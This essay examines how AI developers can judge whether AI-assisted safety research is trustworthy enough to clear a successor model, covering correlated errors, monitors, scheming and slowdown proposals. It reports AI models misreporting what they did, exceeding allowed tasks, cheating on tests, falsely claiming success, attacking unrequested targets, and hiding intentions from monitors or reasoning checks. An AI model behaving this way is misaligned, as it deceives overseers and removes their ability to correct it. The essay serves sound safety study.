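On 28 September 2026, the same day it published its safety case guidelines, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It didn't always tell users accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Astra wasn't the model involved in the 20 September incident.

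This was a judgement about a whole model, and there is no sign that it depended on research by AI agents. But it is a real example of a developer testing a system and then refusing to rely on it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised.

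OpenAI gave up relatively little by refusing in this case. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so B was only the new version's improvement over it. The company could also keep the underlying model and train it further. According to thezvi, who thought OpenAI could easily skip a version, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

The tests may have been too pessimistic, since OpenAI's researchers have found that models can behave worse in tests than in real use. If so, the company gave up a modest improvement for a while. If it had ignored a correct warning, it would have given many people a model that was more deceptive and more likely to act without permission. When B is small and L is much larger, even weak evidence of a problem can justify refusal.

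Releasing a corrected version requires stronger evidence. If OpenAI trains GPT-6.1 Astra until it passes the tests it failed, those tests will no longer be independent evidence that the faults are gone.

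## What happens when safe-looking findings support a dangerous decision?

A developer deciding whether to release a model relies on many findings. When researchers were using those findings only to choose experiments, reviewers may have correctly judged that an error in any one of them would be quick to expose and easy to undo. But a mistaken release can go unnoticed for a long time and be hard to reverse. The findings may also share an error that nobody would notice by checking them one at a time.

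### One technique, three uses

Models sometimes learn to cheat during training, and this can make them misbehave in unrelated ways. Inoculation prompting is a way to limit this by telling the model in the training prompt that the cheating is allowed, so it is less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. Human researchers developed the technique, but AI agents could find something similar by experiment.

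In a laboratory, researchers can train two small models on the same flawed tasks, one with the prompt and one without, and compare how they behave on other tasks. If the result is wrong, repeating the experiment with new tasks should expose the error within days or weeks, and the researchers can then throw the models away.

An error is harder to notice once the technique is part of a company's training process. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the company used inoculation prompting as a backup when it trained Claude Mythos Preview. A backup can be useless for a long time without anyone realising, because it matters only when something else fails. Anthropic could drop the technique from its next training run, but the existing model would keep whatever it had learned.

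Inoculation prompting also interfered with another safeguard, Anthropic's training monitor. When Anthropic tested the monitor on a set of known cheats, it flagged about 90% of them often enough for each to count as a severe problem. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible.

Anthropic then cited both the monitoring and the inoculation prompting as reasons to think that training hadn't made Mythos Preview dangerous. If a prompt hides a cheat from the monitor and also fails to stop the habit from spreading, both reasons are weaker than they look. Anthropic grouped the two under one line of evidence rather than counting them as independent, and it had other evidence, so a mistake about inoculation prompting probably wouldn't have overturned its conclusion. But if a developer relied heavily on the technique to clear a much more capable model, the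 first sign of a mistake might be serious harm. The same experiment's finding would then belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the grid.

Outsiders can't always tell how a developer has used a piece of research. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model wasn't capable of causing severe harm by scheming. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on this argument when deploying the model or meant it only as exploratory research, so they applied the stricter standard for deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

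### How do many findings become one assessment?

The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe can be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. It estimates the chance that the next model is scheming. That estimate has to be both low enough to justify deployment and calibrated. If a developer put the risk at 1% for each of many models, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming.

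An assessment can be badly overconfident even if every paper behind it reports its own uncertainty accurately. Ten papers that each have a 20% chance of being wrong are strong evidence together if their errors are unrelated, but much weaker evidence if they would all be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues attribute shared errors to the agents, the human reviewers and the research methods. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they may all make the same mistake. Reviewers also share biases, and many papers may use the same interpretability tool or assume the same theory of how models behave. A shared tool is easy to spot, but other connections between papers' errors are unknown, and some appear only when people consider several papers together. These connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that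 assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a fault only 1% of the time, but if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. Once similar reviewers share a blind spot covering more than 1% of faults, adding one reviewer built differently does better than adding any number of similar ones. This assumes the different reviewer's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic because some faults are hard for everyone to see. Still, a company that uses Claude agents to check other Claude agents might gain more from one unrelated model than from another hundred copies of Claude.

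### Ten favourable studies

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all share an unnoticed assumption. They don't put numbers on this example, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Suppose a developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each study has an 80% chance of producing a result that favours safety if the model is safe, and a 40% chance if it is scheming. A favourable result is twice as likely from a safe model, so it doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results multiply those odds by 2^10, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is scheming.

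Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. If it is false, the studies can't distinguish the two kinds of model, and each favours safety with probability 0.8 either way. For a safe model, the chance of n favourable results in a row is still 0.8^n. For a scheming model, it is:

0.8 × 0.4^n + 0.2 × 0.8^n

The first part covers the 80% chance that the assumption is true, and the second covers the 20% chance that it is false. Dividing 0.8^n by this total gives the odds of safety:

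1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5^n + 0.2)

After ten favourable studies, the odds are just under 5 to 1 against scheming, so its probability is about 17%. More studies of the same kind barely help, because 0.5^n shrinks towards zero as n grows and the odds approach 5 to 1 without passing it.

A false assumption could also make the model look safe in every study. For example, researchers might look for signs of scheming in a part of the model where those signs never appear. The table gives the chance of scheming in each case.

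| Favourable studies, with none unfavourable | Studies are independent | 20% chance of a false assumption; studies then favour safety 80% of the time | 20% chance of a false assumption; studies then always favour safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% | 29% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% | 49% |

In the last column, the developer should become less confident after the third study, because a long run of favourable results suggests that the studies couldn't have produced anything else. Two unfavourable results out of ten would be more reassuring than none, because they would prove that the studies can come out either way. The chance of scheming would be about 3% with those two unfavourable results, compared with 41% after ten favourable ones.

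Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They assumed even odds of guilt and a 1% chance that the parade was biased enough for witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. No number of unanimous witnesses could then make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. They point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit him.

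In the alignment example, the mistake could easily change the developer's decision. Suppose, as before, that acting on a true finding gains 10. The developer can justify risking a loss of about 10,000 if the chance of error is 0.1%, but only about 50 if it is 17%. A developer who treated the studies as independent would therefore risk losses up to about 200 times too large.

Discounting each AI-written paper separately because such papers are known to be unreliable would help, but not enough. If the developer lets each favourable study multiply the odds against scheming by 1.5 instead of 2, ten of them still multiply the odds by about 58. The estimated chance of scheming would be 1.7%, about a tenth of what it should be. A developer that distrusted all the papers much more would avoid this mistake, but it would also learn little from good research.

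The 20% figure may also be too pessimistic for an assumption that many people have examined. But if the chance of a false assumption were only 1%, the chance of scheming after ten favourable studies would still be about 1.1%, or 11 times the figure for independent studies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such small doubts matter. An expert who calculates a risk is really giving the risk if the argument is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe is:

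P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In one of their examples, an expert report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the experts made a mistake.

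### How does a mistake reach the next model?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each model helps assess its successor. People first have to confirm that the original agent isn't scheming. For each new model, they then have to judge whether it is scheming and whether they will be able to evaluate its research well enough to assess the next one.

Suppose the assessment of each model generation has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one across ten generations is about 40%. If all ten assessments rely on the same assumption, the chance of any mistake could stay close to 5%, but if that assumption is false, every assessment would be wrong and the later ones couldn't reveal the earlier errors.

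A scheming model could sabotage the research on its successor. Even without sabotage, a false theory that helped clear one model may be accepted as fact by the time researchers assess the next.

Anthropic based its assessment of Mythos Preview partly on the argument that earlier models had shown no signs of coherent, dangerous goals in real use, which suggested that its training methods don't tend to produce such goals. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than previous releases. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people having judged the earlier models correctly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. If that assessment could easily have missed a problem, a clean result for Opus 4.6 is weaker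 evidence about Mythos Preview.

The two models also shared a training error. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that scored the model had access to its written reasoning. This might teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning rather than to stop having them. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with those models may not reveal the error's effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind. Anthropic also trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

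Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the scoring error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It doesn't assume that a model's written reasoning is complete, so its assessment doesn't depend entirely on that reasoning. It judged the overall risk to be very low, but warned that its standard of rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which models visibly misbehaved, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A scheming model that avoided visible incidents wouldn't have given the company the same reason to raise its estimate.

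### The inheritance rule

If a finding supports several decisions and turns out to be false, all of them are affected. Suppose an error would cost 1 in an experiment, 50 in a product's training and 10,000 in the release of a more capable successor. The total is 10,051, which is almost the same as the loss from the release alone. This suggests a working rule: a finding inherits the loss of the gravest decision that rests on it, and reviewers should sort it again whenever its use changes. (If a finding supports many decisions of similar importance, it's better to add up the losses.)

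With a gain of 10 from each decision, a 5% chance that the finding is false would be acceptable for the experiment and the training, where the limits are about 91% and 17%. It would be far too high for the release, where the limit is 0.1%.

One objection is that almost any finding might end up in an overall safety assessment. If reviewers assigned the loss from releasing a scheming model to thousands of findings, they would have to check all of them closely, and they began sorting findings because they didn't have time to do that.

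The rule is less demanding if a decision "rests on" a finding only when the decision might change if the finding were false. In the ten-study example, removing one study raises the chance of scheming only from 16.7% to 16.8%, but removing all ten returns it to 50%. Reviewers therefore also have to consider what happens when several findings fail together. The assumption the studies share matters much more than any single study, so the loss should be assigned to that assumption.

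### Can developers keep the review manageable?

To apply the rule this way, a developer needs a record of what each conclusion depends on. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that connect claims and evidence and use probabilities to show how doubt about one affects the others. If researchers lost confidence in an interpretability tool, they could use this record to find every safety claim that relied on it. Reviewers could also see when someone first cites an old experiment in a release decision, and they should sort the experiment again at that point.

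Many developers and researchers don't keep good enough records for this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies and finds that many kinds of safety case don't specify whether the evidence is independent or how it is linked. Agents could fill in these details with little effort. But a record contains only the dependencies someone has recognised, and agents may overlook an assumption they all share.

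Checking the known shared assumptions can save a lot of work. In the example, if a check reduces the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the chance of scheming falls from 17% to about 2%. Rereading all ten papers might not reduce that chance at all. If the assumption is too hard to check, the developer can look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. One favourable study of equal strength using an unrelated method would reduce the chance of scheming to about 9%, while ten more studies like the first ten would leave it at 17%.

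Barrett and colleagues checked the assumption in DeepMind's safety case that a misaligned AI would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm. They looked for cases where ordinary controls had failed to stop severe harm even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These accidents make it harder to assume that normal oversight would stop any AI that wasn't exceptionally stealthy, though they don't prove that an AI could do such damage on purpose.

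The review took six people about four person-months. This was much less work than reading thousands of papers, but it covered only one safety case and one round of comments. A company that releases a new model every month or two would need faster reviews or more reviewers.

A developer could also reduce the number of papers that people have to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent produces a few new pieces of research that capture what a large collection has found. A second agent reads only these and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the compact version scores higher when the predictions are more accurate. The developer could instead ask an agent to choose the most important papers, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's choice.

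Compactification, which is still a research proposal, would give people something short enough to check, with experiments they could repeat. But the score measures whether the short version matches the originals, so an accurate summary of a thousand mistaken papers would score very well. If both agents came from the same model, the second might also guess the conclusions because it had the same biases. People would therefore still need to check the findings themselves.

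There may also be a point at which reviewers can ignore further studies of the same kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes calculating a ceiling on the confidence that each source of evidence can support. The 5 to 1 limit in the example works similarly. Once a developer is close to that limit, an eleventh favourable study doesn't justify an afternoon of an expert's time. Nobody has worked out how to combine the ceilings for different kinds of evidence, and the paper expresses doubt that the idea would work in real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

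These measures address the objection fairly well for dependencies that people know about, but they don't help with an assumption that nobody has noticed. A developer can't estimate the chance that such an assumption is false by counting the studies that agree, but it can still reduce the loss by giving the new model less access, so that fewer dangerous decisions depend on the assessment.

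## Should AI be trusted where findings can be neither tested nor undone?

Giving a new model less access limits both the harm it can do and how useful it can be. Developers want powerful models for work that needs a lot of access, including research on aligning the next generation. A developer may eventually have to decide whether to rely on AI agents' claim that a much more capable successor isn't scheming. The developer couldn't test the claim safely and might not be able to recover if it were false.

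With a gain of 10 and a loss of 10,000, as in the earlier example, the developer should refuse unless the chance of error is below 0.1%. But that calculation assumes the developer loses nothing by refusing. Some researchers reject this assumption, while others think developers can make such claims easier to test before having to rely on them.

### Getting it right the first time

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do this kind of research reliably the first time. Later experiments correct mistakes well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, researchers could discover a mistake by deploying a misaligned model.

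Training agents on human approval won't make them reliable, because people approve some of the errors. The paper considers two other methods, one of which is to train agents on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. Suppose a developer wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. It could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that does this well may have learned what makes models lie, or only how models behave in those tests. The developer chose the easier task because it had no reliable way to grade the agent's own experiments, so it can't use those grades to find out which the agent learned.

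The other method is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work that they couldn't judge unaided, often by splitting it into smaller questions. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim and a person judges one step on which the whole argument depends. But some of the smaller questions are still hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on one deliberately misaligned model reveals about the successor. Debate can handle a chain of logical deductions, but in a safety assessment people have to combine the answers as probabilities, and the errors in those answers may be correlated.

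The standard that Bowkis and colleagues set is hard to dispute, but it leaves open what a developer should do if no agent meets it. If agents don't assess the successor, people will have to, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human judgement is systematically flawed on the same tasks. They expect agents' errors to be harder to find. They support this with reasoning and examples of mistakes by current models, but not with the comparison between bodies of human and automated research that a developer choosing between the two would want.

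### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith would have agents do testable research first and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. His first target is an AI that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might be able to do it even if they could not build the superintelligence unaided.

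Agents could then run a great many experiments on evaluation. For example, they could plant errors in thousands of research papers and measure which form of debate helps human judges find the most errors. They could also study how a model's behaviour differs between tasks people can check and tasks they can't, or compare ways of detecting scheming. Developers would have better evaluation methods by the time they relied on agents for conceptual research.

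Some developers already start with testable work. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues chose problems where a benchmark measures whether a fix works, citing AISI's argument as one reason.

The later steps are harder, because a form of debate that helps people find planted errors may not help them find the errors agents make naturally. Deciding whether it will is another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Carlsmith also thinks it would be hard, for instance, to use these methods to help typical online crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory. Still, his plan could make the judgement easier, because people would be asking whether a method with a known success rate works in a new case, instead of judging the safety claim with no such record.

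The alignment researcher Jan Leike worries less about how much judgement the work involves. Even a simple experiment contains dozens of small decisions, such as how to organise the code or which results to plot. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AISI paper, argues that nobody can check all these decisions because they run through the whole process, and that closely related models may get the same ones wrong. Leike replies that most of them don't matter much. He expects a period in which agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. If the agents share an error and people notice it, people can change the agents' instructions. He also thinks agents don't need to go far beyond human ability at first, so developers can train them on examples from human alignment researchers.

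Leike is probably right about most plots, but people still have to know which decisions are important. An agent that leaves an odd pattern out of its report has made a small decision, and a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell that it mattered. Leike also considers performance on fuzzy tasks one of the weakest points in the plan and says there has been little progress on it. His reply applies only while people can still evaluate the important results. He doesn't know how to go much beyond that point and expects automated researchers to help work it out.

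### Catching misalignment before it does lasting harm

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman compares safety checks to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He thinks that if an early system with roughly the abilities of a human expert is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this before the harm happens. Many findings would then no longer belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the grid, because the developer could discover the error in time and retrain the model.

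Under Bowman's plan, a developer audits the model several times during training, using largely independent methods. For example, it might examine the model's internals and prompt the model outside its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds part of the training and tries again. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release. Bowman doesn't trust any single method, but he thinks half a dozen good ones would catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early system. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without revealing it in its written reasoning or its internals, and tell a real opportunity to do harm from the many fake ones.

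His main evidence is that thorough testing before release could plausibly have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment developers had seen. For example, Anthropic found a partly trained version of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and reduced the problem by adjusting the training. This record is encouraging, but misalignment that escaped every check wouldn't appear in it. Developers may also catch a fault but not fix it in time. Anthropic had already described the alignment problems that later contributed to its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems.

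Bowman also worries that a developer that keeps retraining until a model passes may eventually select a model that is good at passing.

A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Let m be the chance that an attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and let h be the chance that a misaligned model gets past every check. If aligned models always pass and the developer stops at the first model that does, the chance that this model is misaligned is:

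mh ÷ (mh + 1 − m)

Suppose h is 1%. If half of all attempts produce misaligned models, the developer will need about two attempts, and the model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If 99% do, the developer will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes is about as likely to be misaligned as aligned. A long run of failures is therefore a reason to suspect the model that finally passes.

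Better checks make a big difference. If h is one in a million and 99.9% of attempts produce misaligned models, the developer will need about 1,000 attempts, but the model that passes has only a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. Bowman similarly thinks that excellent checks might survive thousands of cycles, while a developer with only two or three checks could be unlucky after a handful. The calculation is optimistic because it keeps h fixed, whereas a developer that changes its training in response to the checks could unknowingly increase h.

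Bowman expects his approach to weaken once systems are much better than people at reasoning, since they might find ways around its checks that no human tester would think of. He hopes that by then human-level agents will be able to do much of the safety research. AISI's objection applies most directly here. Passing the checks would be evidence that these agents aren't scheming, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but mistaken assessment of their successor.

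### When waiting is dangerous too

A developer that refuses to rely on AI can't make its competitors refuse too. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny start from this problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). They use "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. If a developer is very short of time and can't get more, they think its best option is probably to defer to AIs only slightly above the minimum capability needed for these jobs.

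They don't defend that overall conclusion in the post, but they explain why they would choose weaker AIs over stronger ones. Weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming, are easier to oversee, and would do less damage if stolen. They should also be fast enough, since AIs that only match top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people. The developer would probably need at least a few months to make deferring safe, so it would gain little from even faster AIs. If more capable AIs turned out to be necessary, the weaker ones could study whether to build them.

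Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect the first AIs to be perfect, but they hope that AIs with good enough values and judgement would improve both in their successors, and that those successors would do the same. They are fairly confident that something like this is possible, but they don't know how easily a developer could start the process. If it starts well, they tentatively put the chance of success above 90%, even if the developer has only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

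The case for deferring depends heavily on what would happen otherwise. Suppose that if the developer holds back, there is a 20% chance that a competitor or some other danger causes a loss of 10,000. Refusing then has an average cost, C, of 2,000. If relying on a true finding would remove this danger, the developer should rely on it when the chance of error is below:

(B + C) ÷ (B + L)

With B at 10 and L at 10,000, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 20%. The evidence for the finding is no better than before, and relying on it is still extremely dangerous. But refusing is also dangerous here, because someone else may take away the options that a developer can usually preserve by waiting.

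Developers could easily misuse this argument. They would estimate C themselves, and a company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to think its competitors are reckless. Those competitors can reason the same way about the company. The limit also depends on how much relying on a true finding would reduce the outside danger. If it only halved that danger, the limit would fall from about 20% to 11%.

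Greenblatt and Stastny warn that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky, and say that gaining more time would be much better. They doubt that a developer could ever be justifiably very confident that deferring would go well, and they are very unsure how to estimate the chance of success. Their post also mostly assumes that someone has dealt separately with scheming and with models that behave differently in tests, which are two of the main reasons a finding belongs in this cell. They think that if time were short enough, it could make sense as a last resort to defer even to AIs that were probably scheming.

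They also see risks from the developers. A company might keep building more capable models and call this safety work, because deferring to AIs sounds more frightening than training better ones. Or it might defer to its AIs and then ignore their advice to slow down.

### How much time could a slowdown gain?

Anything that makes waiting safer reduces the pressure to trust an AI too early. If an agreement between developers cut the chance of an outside catastrophe from 20% to 2%, the acceptable chance of error in the example would fall to about 2%. The developer could then refuse a finding it might otherwise have risked trusting. Carlsmith also considers restraint extremely important, because even excellent automated researchers need time to do the work.

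In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time as alignment, interpretability, better testing and fixing operational weaknesses such as poor monitoring.

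In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He instead proposes a law that would keep each significantly more capable model out of research on improving future models for 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this period.

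Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Safety and alignment research are exempt from the 14-day rule, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let safety research catch up, but it means the rule gives people no extra time to evaluate a new model before the company uses it for alignment research.

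In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, uses his group's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. By this estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout this period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. According to the model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during such a delay, so the company can make up much of the time.

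These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even on that generous assumption, the longer wait would gain much less than a year.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. So he also thinks waiting can become too dangerous.

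Lifland's estimate of many years and Greenblatt and Stastny's estimate of about a month refer to different things. The month is the lead that AIs might need after a good start, not counting the time people need to provide that start. Greenblatt and Stastny are also looking for the best option when time is short, while Lifland is asking what it would take to make the risk very small.

A company acting alone can't gain many years. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's first essay. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to restrain China.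 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely, or how he would know if they couldn't.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects instead that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would control AI. A fixed waiting period would give a regulator less discretion than the power to block a model would, but Amodei wants the government to have that power too.

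It is also hard to check whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date. The blog accepts that some delay took place, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, but says the dates rest on Anthropic's word. Independent evaluators inside the companies could confirm such dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators roughly the access that employees have, though Zvi says the evaluators' actual access falls short.

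Competitors' responses to one company's delay would provide better evidence about time. If they slowed down too, or if China and the United States agreed on limits that inspectors could verify, people who favour deferring early would have less reason to hurry. If competitors caught up, the case for a delay by one company would be weaker. If Anthropic's six-week delay led to a clear improvement in outside tests of its next model, this would support Amodei's claim that developers now know how to use extra time.

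### Do lessons from weaker models carry over?

The value of that time depends partly on whether researchers can learn about dangerous models by studying safer ones. Amodei says that slowing down to study the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models can teach researchers a great deal. Bowman expects the first human-level research agents to differ from current models more in degree than in kind. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested on systems weaker than humans will keep working on systems stronger than humans.

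The results so far are mixed and cover only small steps. The fixes for ten alignment failures carried over to somewhat larger models, but the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no clear difference. Neither experiment involved a model more capable than the people studying it.

Developers could build a more useful record by writing down, before training each new model, how well they expect each alignment method and audit to work on it. Independent evaluators could later check these predictions against the results. If the predictions stayed accurate over several generations, including a few large jumps in capability, the AISI authors would have reason to be more optimistic. A method that worked on five generations and failed without warning on the sixth should worry Bowman. People would still have to extrapolate beyond human ability, but they would know how often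 earlier extrapolations had failed.

### Would a serious error show early?

Plans that rely on correcting faults work only if dangerous ones first appear in a mild form. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that this can happen. The agents' behaviour was alarming, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the industry may have less than a year to act on the warning.

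Other behaviour has changed more abruptly. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 reacted strongly to a line about being in a benchmark, and someone who had studied only Fable 5.1 would have had little warning. A scheming model might also hide the milder forms of its behaviour, so the period before a disaster could look just like success.

An early sign is useful only if people understand it in time. OpenAI took about four months to trace its models' goblin habit, longer than the 90-day wait Amodei proposes. If a serious fault took as long to trace, the new model could already be helping to build its successor before anyone knew the cause.

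Developers could review each serious fault to see whether earlier models had shown a milder version, whether existing checks had caught it, and how long the company took to respond. A long list of faults that people noticed early and fixed would support Bowman's plan. Even one severe fault with no earlier sign, in a model that had passed a full set of good checks, would be strong evidence against relying on the plan.

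### Does skill on checkable work extend to the rest?

Developers can train agents on a growing range of tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding, and some people expect this to improve the agents' judgement on other tasks. Models already write well, for example, although good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues think this example proves little, because people can usually recognise good writing and developers can therefore train models directly on human feedback about it. Developers can't train models to assess safety this way if people don't recognise a good assessment.

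Current models also behave worse on some of the hardest tasks. Besides Claude Opus 4.7's cheating on impossible coding tasks, Bowkis and colleagues cite GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. An agent that can't solve an alignment problem might also falsely claim success, which would be harder to catch without a program to run. But the coding tasks were contrived, so the 29% rate may not apply to ordinary research.

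Commercial pressure may solve part of the problem. Customers will pay for agents that do good work on tasks that are fairly hard to check, and Greenblatt and Stastny think this could produce a reasonable fraction of the necessary progress. Carlsmith adds that similar difficulties could slow capabilities research, so companies have a strong reason to solve them. Neither argument is very reassuring about scheming, because a scheming model waiting for an opportunity would look just as good to customers as an honest one, and perhaps better.

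Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. A developer could train agents using only feedback from non-experts, who would get whatever AI help the developer hopes to use later. Experts would then mark the results. The non-experts would stand in for everyone who will have to judge research beyond their understanding. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

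Developers would have better grounds for trusting agents on work that nobody can mark if the experts' marks rose along with the non-experts' approval across many subjects. If approval rose while the marks stayed the same, the agents would only have become more convincing, and developers would have learned this before any decision about a successor depended on it.
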